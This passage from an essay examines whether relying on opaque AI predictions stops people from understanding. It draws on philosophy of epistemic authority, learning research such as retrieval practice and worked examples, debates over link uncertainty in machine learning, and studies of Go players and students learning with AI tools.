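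Hills has said that understanding requires a kind of control over ideas that comes from practice. Hazlett replies that we can at least imagine someone gaining an ability without practising, as Neo does in the film *The Matrix* when he has kung fu downloaded into his brain. He also gives a real example, the chef Jacques Pépin's way of testing whether a steak is done. If you touch your index finger lightly to your thumb, the muscle below the thumb feels as firm as rare meat. Adding the middle finger gives medium rare, and so on up to the little finger for well done. Hazlett says that anyone who has heard this can test a steak correctly the first time.

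The hypothetical pill shows that effort isn't part of the definition of understanding. Only evidence about how people learn can settle whether effort causes understanding or just accompanies it, because that depends on how human minds work.

An implant that supplies answers could replace the pill in this example. Michael Lynch, a philosopher who writes about the internet, calls this sort of technology "neuromedia", and Pritchard has discussed it too. When a woman with the implant wonders why the house burned down, "faulty wiring" comes to mind as quickly as her own name. She is in the same position as the boy, except that her answer comes from the implant instead of a fire chief.

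The implant's owner doesn't understand the fire because she doesn't see how the wiring is connected to it. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the woman who took the pill made no effort either. If the implant worked only after ten minutes of exhausting concentration, its owner would work hard for every answer and understand the fire no better. Effort would help only if it led her to see the connection.

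A better implant might also answer every what-if question. Its owner would do well in an examination, and the examiner couldn't take the device away. Her understanding of the fire would depend on whether she could work out one answer from another herself. If each answer arrived separately and she could only repeat it, she would be reporting someone else's reasoning. If the implant gave her the connections between answers in a form she could reason with, it would have the same effect as the pill. Someone who counts the implant as part of her mind might say that its reasoning is already hers, but that is much harder to say of a program that a doctor consults on a hospital computer.

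So the second premise is partly right. Leaving aside pills and implants, people who understand something have actively taken in its connections, fitting them to what they already grasp until they can reason with them. This may take years, an afternoon with a good teacher, or, in the case of a dryer, no noticeable time.

### Experts who give no reasons

Even when people could grasp the connections, trying may seem pointless if an expert already has the answer. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority gives people reasons that replace their own, so they don't weigh its command against them. Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. On her view, which philosophers call the pre-emption thesis, someone who learns what an authority believes should believe it too, and the authority's belief should replace all her own reasons on the question.

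Some invented numbers show its appeal. An expert answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson answers 70, and their mistakes are independent of each other. They can be expected to disagree on 34 questions:

- The expert is right and the layperson wrong on 100 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 27.
- The layperson is right and the expert wrong on 100 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 7.

If the layperson can't tell which seven those are, she does best by following the expert every time, because whenever she follows her own reasoning instead, she is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

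The thesis doesn't require blind obedience. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, repeats Zagzebski's example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as an authority. He also cites Thomas Grundmann, who thinks laypeople can check experts using reasons from outside the subject, such as disagreement from other experts or a logical mistake in the expert's reasoning. Someone using a program that gives only a verdict can still look for disagreement, but has no reasoning to check for mistakes.

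In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objected to the thesis that an authority's opinion should replace a person's own reasons. He calls this a "Hobbesian" approach and thinks it does especially badly when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a student has worked out why a theorem is true, and her teacher confirms it. If the teacher's opinion replaces her reasons, she now believes the theorem because the teacher does, and no longer because of her own proof. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" approach, in which a good authority gives people reason to adopt a belief and also helps them see how their own reasons fit in, so that they understand the subject better.

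Zagzebski's defenders could answer that the student can remember her proof without basing her belief on it. She would then keep her understanding, at least for a while. Psychologists would have to test whether people keep thinking about reasons that no longer affect what they believe. The calculation above doesn't settle the dispute between Jäger and Zagzebski, because it counts only right answers and Jäger's complaint is about understanding.

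Rejecting pre-emption doesn't mean that laypeople may ignore experts, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) discusses what laypeople would still owe them. That may depend partly on what laypeople want. As Jäger notes, one person may know more while another understands more. He also suggests that an authority should be able and willing to help others reach their own goals. Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, likewise ties authority to abilities, including ones directed at novices.

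By these standards, a program that gives accurate verdicts without reasons can be an authority on what is true but not on why it is true. Hazlett observes that people who accept a historian's word can "pass the buck" to the historian when someone asks for the evidence. A doctor who accepts a program's risk estimate can likewise refer questions to the company that made the program. The company can show how often such estimates are right, but it may be unable to say what puts this patient at risk.

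Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 4 per cent and the program then gives 2. If she follows the pre-emption thesis, she writes down 2 and moves on. A Socratic colleague would tell her which factor she had overrated. The program can't do that, but the disagreement might prompt her to recheck the patient's file and find that she was wrong to think the patient's aunt had had cancer.

Malfatti would say that the doctor depended on the program only for a prompt. She retells a story about the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who watched a man at night pass in and out of the light of street lamps and wondered whether electrons might really vanish between interactions. The man didn't know he was helping, and the understanding was entirely Heisenberg's. A program's verdict, given without reasons, can help a doctor in the same way if she has made her own estimate, the verdict contradicts it,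 and she thinks the disagreement is worth investigating.

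## How mental effort helps people learn

No real pill can give someone an understanding of wiring, so whether effort produces understanding depends on how people learn. Psychologists had been running experiments on this for decades before people could get answers from chatbots.

### Doing well in practice

A student who solves ten algebra problems in a row may be unable to solve a similar one a month later. Psychologists therefore distinguish learning from performance, which is how well someone does during or just after practice. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support retention and transfer. *Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020) defines retention as keeping knowledge or a skill over periods such as weeks, months or years.

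People and animals can learn without performing any better. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment from 1930 in which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food until day 11, and before then they made as many errors as rats that never found any. Once the food appeared, they quickly did about as well as rats that had found food from the start, so they must have been learning the layout while they seemed to wander.

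Performance can also improve without much lasting learning. A swimmer who practises one stroke for 20 minutes before starting the next will probably improve faster during the session than one who keeps switching between strokes. But research on other skills suggests that the swimmer who switches will retain more.

Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve learning, such as spacing out study sessions. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) describes a theory that a difficulty helps only if it prompts thinking that is relevant to the material and that the learner would not have done anyway. Bad lighting, for example, makes a textbook harder to read but doesn't make anyone think about the subject. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) raises the concern that an AI assistant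 could remove the useful difficulties along with the unhelpful ones.

### Producing an answer instead of reading it

In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave people a rule, a word and a first letter, such as "synonym", "rapid" and "f", and asked them for the missing word ("fast"). At other times people just read the word. In all five experiments, people remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read, according to Matuschak's *Slamecka, N. J., & Graf, P. (1978). The generation effect*. Psychologists call this the generation effect.

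*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 310 experiments. On average, people remembered 58 per cent of what they had produced themselves and 48 per cent of what they had read. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which may mean that some small studies that found little or no effect were never published. After allowing for this, the researchers still estimated an advantage of 8 percentage points.

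People don't remember more when producing the word is harder. In experiments that compared easy and hard versions of the task, the advantage over reading was 18 points for the easy version and 17 for the hard one. Producing meaningless non-words gave no advantage. When the test was about visual details, such as the colour of the letters, people who had only read the words did slightly better. Coming up with a synonym makes people think about meaning, so they remember the word but pay less attention to how it looks.

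These experiments tested memory, mostly for single words. Schindler and Richter analysed 20 studies of whole texts, in which people filled in missing letters or words, or put scrambled material in order, instead of reading the text intact. They learned more, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, which would put the average person who did the extra work ahead of about 66 per cent of those who just read.

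For factual texts, putting scrambled sentences in order helped by 0.77 standard deviations, while filling in missing letters helped by only 0.23. This may be because people have to consider how ideas are related to put sentences in order, whereas they can fill in letters one word at a time. However, only 6 of the 129 results measured whether people could draw inferences or identify themes that ran through a text. The average advantage in those results was 0.21, with too much uncertainty to rule out no advantage. The generation effect is therefore good evidence that effort helps people remember, but it provides little evidence about whether effort helps them understand.

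### Recalling what one has read

Students often revise by rereading their notes. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) compared rereading with trying to recall the material. In one experiment, students read a short passage about the sun or sea otters. Some then reread it during three further periods, while others spent those periods writing down whatever they could remember, without being told what they had missed.

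| When students took the final test | Read in all four periods | Read once, then recalled three times |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 83% | 71% |
| After a week | 40% | 61% |

The first group had read the passage about 14 times on average, and the second between three and four times. The recall periods were longer than the reading periods, so extra time might explain part of the difference. But in another experiment, where both activities took seven minutes, students who practised recall still remembered 56 per cent of the ideas after a week, compared with 42 per cent for those who reread. Both experiments measured memory, by counting the ideas each student could reproduce.

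In 2011 Karpicke and a colleague ran an experiment that came closer to testing understanding. Some students practised recalling a text, while others kept the text in front of them and drew concept maps, which are diagrams of how ideas are related. A week later both groups answered questions about facts in the text and questions that required combining several ideas. The students who had practised recall did better on both kinds of question, scoring 67 per cent overall against 45 per cent for those who had drawn maps.

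Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated the experiment with 49 students and again found an advantage for recall, though a smaller one. But Mayrhofer, Kuhbandner and Frischholz (2023), in *Re-examining the testing effect as a learning strategy*, noticed that the comparison was unfair, because the students practising recall had another five minutes to memorise the text between their two attempts and the students drawing maps did not.

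Mayrhofer and colleagues tested 230 people using the same text. On the factual questions, the recall group scored 73 per cent and those who only drew maps scored 59. A third group, who spent the last five minutes memorising their maps but had no extra time overall, scored 70, and the gap between them and the recall group could easily be chance. This suggests that recall has no special advantage over other demanding ways of studying. However, people who memorise a map may well test themselves on it, so recall may have helped them too.

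People who had drawn maps did better than the recall group on the questions that required combining ideas, by 78 per cent to 71. This may be because drawing connections helps people reason with them later. But there were only two such questions, and Mayrhofer and colleagues rightly treat the result as tentative.

The evidence that recall helps with transfer is better when recall is compared with just seeing the material again. In 2018 Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard combined 192 results and found that practising recall improved people's answers to new kinds of question by about 0.4 standard deviations.

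### Explaining, and trying before being taught

Explaining a text to themselves can help students understand it better than rereading it does. In 1994, Michelene Chi and her colleagues gave 24 eighth-grade students a text about how blood circulates. Fourteen of them had to explain each line to themselves after reading it, and the other ten read the whole text twice. The students took a test before and after reading. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among those who explained the text and by 22 among those who read it twice.

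Some questions asked about the purpose of a part of the system when the text only implied it, so students couldn't answer by repeating a sentence. All the students who explained the most came to understand correctly how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body, but many of the others did not. However, the researchers hadn't assigned these students to explain more than the rest of their group, and they may simply have been more able. A 2018 meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues gives stronger evidence that prompting people to explain things to themselves helps them learn, with an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations.

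The students in Chi's study worked hard to make sense of a text about how the heart works, but they didn't have to discover this for themselves. Someone who reads a good explanation on a screen could work to understand it in the same way.

In experiments that the learning researcher Manu Kapur published in 2014, some ninth-grade students tried to invent a way to measure how spread out a set of numbers is before a teacher taught them the standard deviation. Others had the lesson first and then worked on problems. Both groups learned to do the calculation well, but the students who had tried first understood the concept better and were better at transferring what they had learned to new kinds of problem.

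In his second experiment, some students looked at other students' failed attempts before the lesson. They did better than students who had the lesson first, but not as well as students who made their own attempts. So people can get part of the benefit from someone else's work.

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems before the lesson did better on average than those who had the lesson first, by 0.36 standard deviations, but children in second to fifth grade tended to do better when the lesson came first. Kapur's students eventually received a lesson, so his results support struggling with a problem before learning the solution, but don't show that students should be left to find it alone.

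### When solving problems gets in the way

The educational psychologist John Sweller has long argued that beginners often learn more from seeing how to solve a problem than from solving it. In 1985 he and Graham Cooper taught algebra to some students by giving them problems to solve, and to others by giving them many of the same problems with the solutions written out, called worked examples. The students given worked examples spent less time learning, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they did no better on problems with a different structure. In 1987 Cooper and Sweller found that worked examples could also help students solve differently structured problems when they had more practice.

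Sweller's explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A beginner solving an equation has to remember the goal, compare it with the current line and search for a move that might help. This takes effort but leaves little attention for noticing which moves suit which kinds of equation. With a worked example, the student can attend to that pattern. A 2023 meta-analysis by Christina Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples improved results in mathematics by 0.48 standard deviations on average. Prompting students to explain the examples to themselves did not seem to increase the benefit, which is surprising given what Chi found.

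Sweller and Kapur made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Kapur gave all his students a lesson on the concept and tested whether they should try problems before or after it. Sweller and Cooper compared ways for students to spend their practice time. A student could learn well by trying a problem, having the lesson and then studying worked examples. There is still disagreement about how much a beginner gains from trying a problem before the lesson, and the results for younger children favour Sweller.

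The advantage of worked examples also disappears as people learn more. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and their colleagues taught trade apprentices to write programs for controlling machinery. Inexperienced apprentices learned more from worked examples, but after more training they learned more by solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows the steps gains little from reading them again, but solving a problem gives them practice in choosing which steps to use.

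A trainee doctor might therefore learn more at first from studying an expert's estimate of a patient's breast cancer risk, with the effect of each factor written out. Later, the trainee might learn more by making their own estimate before looking at the expert's. In both cases, the useful effort goes into understanding how the factors affect the risk.

The experiments therefore support the second premise only as a claim about how people usually come to understand things. But worked examples don't show that people can learn from answers alone, because a worked example includes the steps.

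### Why people misjudge what they have learned

People are often bad at telling when they aren't learning, so they may not put in more effort when they need to. At the end of the first session, the students in Roediger and Karpicke's study rated how well they would remember the passage in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had only reread it gave an average rating of 4.8, while those who had practised recall three times gave 4.0. As the table shows, the rereaders then remembered much less.

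Bjork (1999) warned that learners can be "fooled by their own performance" during training. A passage feels familiar by the fourth reading, and readers can easily mistake that familiarity for knowledge. Trying to recall the passage is less pleasant because it shows people what they have forgotten. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) argue that people often misunderstand how learning works, so they manage their studying badly and misjudge the results.

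Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found a similar mistake in physics classes at Harvard in 2019. Some students listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved problems. Others tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for a second topic. Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher after working on the problems themselves, yet they felt they had learned less. They took the test at the end of the class, so the study can't show whether they still knew more a month later.

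Searching the internet can also make people overconfident. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, while others had no internet access. The people who had searched then rated themselves better at explaining unrelated things without help. This happened even when the researchers gave the other group the same explanations to read. The experiments measured confidence and didn't show that searching had made anyone worse at explaining.

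Another well-known finding about the internet is less secure. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that difficult questions make people think of computers, but Camerer and colleagues couldn't replicate this. The original researchers later pointed out differences in the procedure. Camerer's team thought these were unlikely to explain the failed replication but couldn't rule it out.

People overestimate their understanding even without a search engine. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for facts, such as countries' capitals, and for procedures, such as how to bake a cake.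 In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio found in preregistered experiments that people also lowered their ratings after trying to explain how political policies work.

Someone can know that pressing the handle flushes the toilet but not notice that they don't know why until they try to explain it. A person who always has an answer available may rarely need to try to explain things.

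## What an opaque prediction leaves out

The argument's third premise is that relying on *opaque* predictions removes the reasoning through which people come to understand things. If the opacity does the damage, people should learn from systems that give reasons for their answers and learn little from systems that nobody can follow, but neither expectation has held up well.

A short course would help a nurse who finds a scoring formula opaque. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) distinguishes this kind of opacity from a stronger one. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if human nature prevents them from ever knowing all of its relevant steps. Humphreys thought most computer simulations are like this, because they involve far too many calculations for any person or group to follow. Training could not make a climate simulation transparent in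 this sense, for example. In his view, such methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise".

People may not need that much transparency, though. Humphreys himself mentions an old dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument must know how it works to know that it displays something real. If they don't need to, Beisbart suggests, many details of a simulation may be just as irrelevant. A climate scientist can see the sea level a model gives for each decade, but she can't check every addition the computer made. Checking them would probably tell her little about why the sea is rising.

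### Understanding a model and understanding the world

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individuals' housing preferences alone could racially segregate a city, without any racist institutions. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest free square. He repeated this until no coin had to move. The two kinds of coin ended up in separate clusters.

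In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan uses this example to distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the world. Someone who wants to know why cities are segregated doesn't need to follow each coin, or to know whether Schelling used a board or a computer. But they do need evidence that real people move house for the reason the model assumes. Researchers tested this only many years later and found limited support for it. Until then, the model was only a possible explanation of segregation.

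Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it leaves the link between the model and the world in doubt. She argues that link uncertainty is the main obstacle to understanding the world with deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting up to hundreds of millions of numerical weights. She thinks the opacity of these networks matters much less.

She compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

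Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict which diseases patients would develop. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult, but surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its builders suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that a patient will get the disease. Sullivan concludes that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Its predictions suggest connections worth investigating, but they don't yet explain why patients fall ill.

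The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly told a gay person from a straight one 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth affects both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features the network used reflected grooming or how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Despite its accuracy, the network therefore gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

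The three networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain why they offer such different amounts of understanding. This is a good argument, but it offers little reassurance to someone who only receives predictions. Sullivan accepts that a person who knows only a system's inputs and outputs will understand very little by using it. The scientists in her examples know how they trained their networks and can check roughly what the networks respond to. A doctor reading a risk score off a screen usually knows neither. In the melanoma example, much of the understanding also comes from what doctors already knew about moles, and a patient who photographs her own arm lacks that knowledge.

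### Checking the link without looking inside

Critics of Sullivan's argument doubt that anyone can deal with link uncertainty without examining how the network works. Schelling's rule fits into a sentence, so people can reason about what the coins will do, but nobody can write down the rule a large neural network has learned in a form people could reason with. Researchers who don't know which features a network uses can't be sure that it is right for the right reasons. It might have learned something like the pattern that made asthma seem to protect people from pneumonia. Finding out would tell them more about both the network and its link to the world, so the two kinds of understanding are hard to separate.

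A network's success can reveal little about what it has learned. In an experiment published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on a collection of images, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "lorry", and trained ordinary networks on the result. The networks learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to find. Testing a network on new images can show that it has done more than memorise, but not which patterns it found.

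Sullivan partly agrees with the critics in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, which argues that when a mistaken conclusion could do serious social harm, researchers need stronger outside evidence and also need to see more of how the model works. The example is again the network that guessed sexual orientation. Its builders used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and found that it relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle. Even this rough look inside the network exposed the weak link. But Sullivan warns that saliency maps can mislead, since a map sometimes looks the same for two different classifications.

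Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misdescribed what is missing. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine learning models to simplified "toy" models like Schelling's. Jensen objects that machine learning models have an empirical basis from the start, and that Sullivan exaggerates how much they explain. Jensen thinks scientists lack knowledge of what causes the patterns in the data, and calls this gap "mechanism uncertainty". On this view the models are phenomenological, meaning that they describe regularities without identifying their causes. A tide table compiled from past records is a simple example.

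The program that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms fits Jensen's description better than Sullivan's. Its large test is good evidence that its scores are linked to cancer. Doctors still don't know which features of the tissue connect the two, so they can't tell from the score whether changing the tissue would lower a woman's risk.

*Position* (2026), a paper about using complex models in scientific discovery, points out that several mechanisms can fit the same observations, and that even unlimited observations of the same kind may not rule any of them out. Researchers have to add assumptions about how what they measured relates to what they want to know. The paper applies this to scientists who ask a language model to explain a pattern. The model can offer a plausible explanation, but the scientist also needs to know which other explanations fit the data.

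This suggests that opacity is not the only problem. A formula short enough to fit on a card can be transparent and still rest on a correlation that nobody can explain. A doctor who used it would know how it calculated a patient's estimated risk and could work out how the estimate would change if the patient were older, but she couldn't say why age matters.

### Skill with an opaque tool

Scientists who work with AI every day learn something from it, and Stuart (2025) argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that this can be a kind of understanding too. On his account, people have pragmatic understanding of a system when they have the skills to manipulate it reliably for their own purposes and deserve credit for gaining those skills. Being able to spot a tumour in an X-ray counts because it takes practice, but simply being able to see the X-ray doesn't, because sighted people did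 nothing to earn their sight.

Stuart thinks that AI systems can't have this kind of understanding, since they aren't responsible for what they can do, but that scientists can gain it by learning to use AI as a tool. He also says that a laboratory using AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has some pragmatic understanding of how proteins fold, because the relevant abilities are spread across the scientists and their instruments.

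It is less clear that anyone in that laboratory could explain why a protein folds as it does. A biologist might know which proteins AlphaFold handles badly and how to use its predictions to plan an experiment, yet be unable to say how changing part of a protein would affect its shape without running the program again. Stuart partly allows for this. He says that scientists primarily come to understand the tool, and only indirectly what they study with it, although he thinks this can be a basis for later explanations.

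Stuart also makes effort part of his definition, but the imaginary pill that gives someone an electrician's grasp of wiring counts against this. He allows that people can pick up very simple skills with little effort, such as recognising a new traffic sign, although he calls this a deviant kind of pragmatic understanding. Even someone who accepts his whole account should think that it matters how people use a system, because a scientist who spends months finding out what a program can do develops far more skill than someone who copies down its answer.

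### Whether explanations bring the learning back

The obvious remedy for opacity is to show an explanation with the answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from such explanations. They showed people pictures of two meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each person answered three questions about each of eight facts, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. The first question measured what they already knew, the second sometimes came with help, and the third, about different meals, measured what they had learned.

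The help came from a "Meal Assistant", which the researchers described as an experimental computer system that was usually right. They had actually written its advice themselves, and it was always right. In one experiment, people saw its recommendation and an explanation together. In another, they chose a meal first, then saw both and could change their minds. In the last, they saw only the explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out the answer.

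For comparison, everyone also answered some questions without the assistant. After some of these they found out only whether they were right, and after others they also read the explanation. The table shows how much of the possible improvement people made, so someone who went from half right to three-quarters right would score 0.5.

| Help from the assistant | Learning with this help | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" | Learning when also given the explanation |
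|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People gave better answers while they had any of the three kinds of help. But when the assistant recommended an answer, they learned no more than they did with no explanation. When they had to work out the answer from the explanation themselves, they learned about as much as they did from being corrected. The researchers repeated the last experiment with new participants and got the same result.

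The most surprising result is in the second row of the table. People answered before seeing the recommendation, so they had already done some thinking, but they still didn't learn. When the researchers instead corrected people's answers and gave the same explanation, people learned a good deal. They had to answer first in both cases, so the effort of answering can't account for the difference. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read an explanation more carefully when it comes as feedback on their own answer, or that they may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reason for it. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see a prediction may therefore protect their learning less than one would hope.

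The study has limits as a test of understanding. Applying a fact about avocados to a new meal is a modest form of transfer, but it doesn't require knowing how one thing depends on another. The questions came within minutes of each other, nothing was at stake, and the participants weren't experts. The researchers also never compared the three kinds of help in a single experiment. Explanations alone didn't help everyone equally. People who said they enjoy thinking hard scored 0.39, while those who enjoy it less scored 0.26.

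Research on navigation supports the same conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina describe a study by Dey and colleagues in which everyone could see their position on a map, but only some people also saw arrows showing where to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but the people without arrows learned more. A map with arrows is hardly opaque, but the arrows made it unnecessary to read the map.

An answer with an explanation can still teach people something if the explanation addresses what they are likely to get wrong. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of 628 people. Most systems explain why they chose an answer. The researchers instead predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In a task about meals, for example, the explanation might say that the pasta looks heavier but the salad contains an avocado. People who saw these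 explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who had seen ordinary ones, and they were no less accurate while they had the AI's help.

Explanations can also do harm. Philipp Spitzer and colleagues gave 160 people help from an AI and found that when it gave correct advice with incorrect explanations, people picked up faulty reasoning and did worse once the help was gone. Checking only whether the advice was right would have missed this. The problem matters in practice because the explanations that accompany an opaque system are often simplified accounts of what it does. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defends such accounts by comparing them to idealised scientific models, which aid understanding although they are strictly false. That defence holds only if the simplification leaves out things the user doesn't need, and Spitzer's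 participants had no way of telling whether that was so.

### Go players and grandmasters

Professional players of the board game Go have learned a good deal from the programs that overtook them, which suggests that opacity itself doesn't stop people learning. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professionals soon began training with similar programs, whose judgements come from neural networks that nobody can follow in detail.

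Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The players' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

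The players did much more than look up the best move. These programs can display an estimated chance of winning for every promising move, along with the predicted replies. A player reviewing a lost game can try different moves and see how the estimate changes, but has to look for the reason by playing on. An earlier study by Shin and two other researchers suggested that players gained more from seeing these evaluations than from AlphaGo's published games. After studying with the program, players had to play their own matches without it.

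Some of the improvement may come from memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed about 750,000 professional moves and found that players improved most early in the game, when memorising the openings a program plays most often would help most. Both studies also used a program to judge play, so a player who copied its moves without understanding them would still score well. The increase in new moves suggests that players did more than copy, but nobody tested whether they could explain their choices.

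A chess experiment by Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) provides better evidence of transfer. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for ideas that rarely appear in human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

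Nobody explained the ideas to the grandmasters in words. They had to compare the positions and work out what AlphaZero's moves had in common, and decades of experience helped them do it. But each of them solved only a few puzzles, and there was no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. The system was also less opaque to them than it would be to an ordinary user, because the researchers had worked hard to find ideas that a person might be able to learn.

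These cases are strong counterexamples to the claim that people can't learn from opaque systems, but they don't show that people learn just by using them. The players already understood their games very well, wanted to improve, and could ask about as many alternative moves as they liked. By contrast, a doctor who receives a patient's five-year cancer risk has a single number, can't see how a different family history would change it, and may wait years to find out whether the patient falls ill.

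### Producing more and understanding less

Like the Go players, scientists have expertise and a strong interest in finding things out. But the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead to a kind of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They thought AI would encourage several illusions. Scientists might believe they understand a phenomenon because they have a model that predicts it. They might also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that suit AI tools. For instance, a psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model can study what people say about pain, but not how they behave when they are in it. Finally, scientists might think AI has no point of view, although its training data and designers give it one.

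Messeri and Crockett extend the illusion of explanatory depth from everyday objects, such as zips and toilets, to science. They argue that scientists may mistake what an AI tool can do for what they themselves understand, just as people often mistake other people's knowledge for their own. This is plausible, but they did not test it in an experiment. Scientists also publish their explanations for rivals to criticise, which may make them less prone to the illusion than people explaining everyday objects.

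Later evidence mostly concerns their claim about narrowing. In 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues published an analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with an almost 5 per cent smaller range of topics. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, because more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. Counts of papers and topics also don't measure whether the scientists understood their subjects any less.

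Someone who agrees with Sullivan could reply to Messeri and Crockett that a prediction is where the scientific work starts. Deep Patient's predictions might lead researchers to run a trial and discover why certain patients fall ill. But people have less reason to pay for a trial when the prediction is already good enough to use. Go players find out how much they have understood whenever they play without the program, but scientists can use a successful prediction for years without facing a similar test.

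## What people learn when AI does the work

Researchers can take the AI tool away and ask people to carry on alone, a test that scientists may never face. They have done this with school pupils, university students and programmers who used AI while learning something new. These trials provide evidence on whether understanding fails to form, as the fourth premise says, but not on whether experts lose understanding they already have.

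Fan distinguishes the kind of help a system is designed to give, such as complete answers, hints, or comments on the learner's own attempt, from how much of the thinking the learner does. The two are easy to confuse in such trials, but a student can click through hints without thinking or check every line of a complete answer. Researchers can randomly assign the kind of help but not how much each student thinks. A trial can therefore show that a chatbot lowered people's later scores without showing that the scores fell because people did less of the thinking.

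### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and a second used a tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Both tools were built on GPT-4. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). All the students then took an exam without help.

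Students who used the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Students who used the tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. The tutor's hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Some students may have learned less because they picked up bad methods from the plain chatbot, not because it gave answers instead of hints. The broadcaster KQED reports that the chatbot solved only about half the problems correctly and used a wrong method 42 per cent of the time, whereas the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* says students who used the chatbot felt they had learned as much as their peers.

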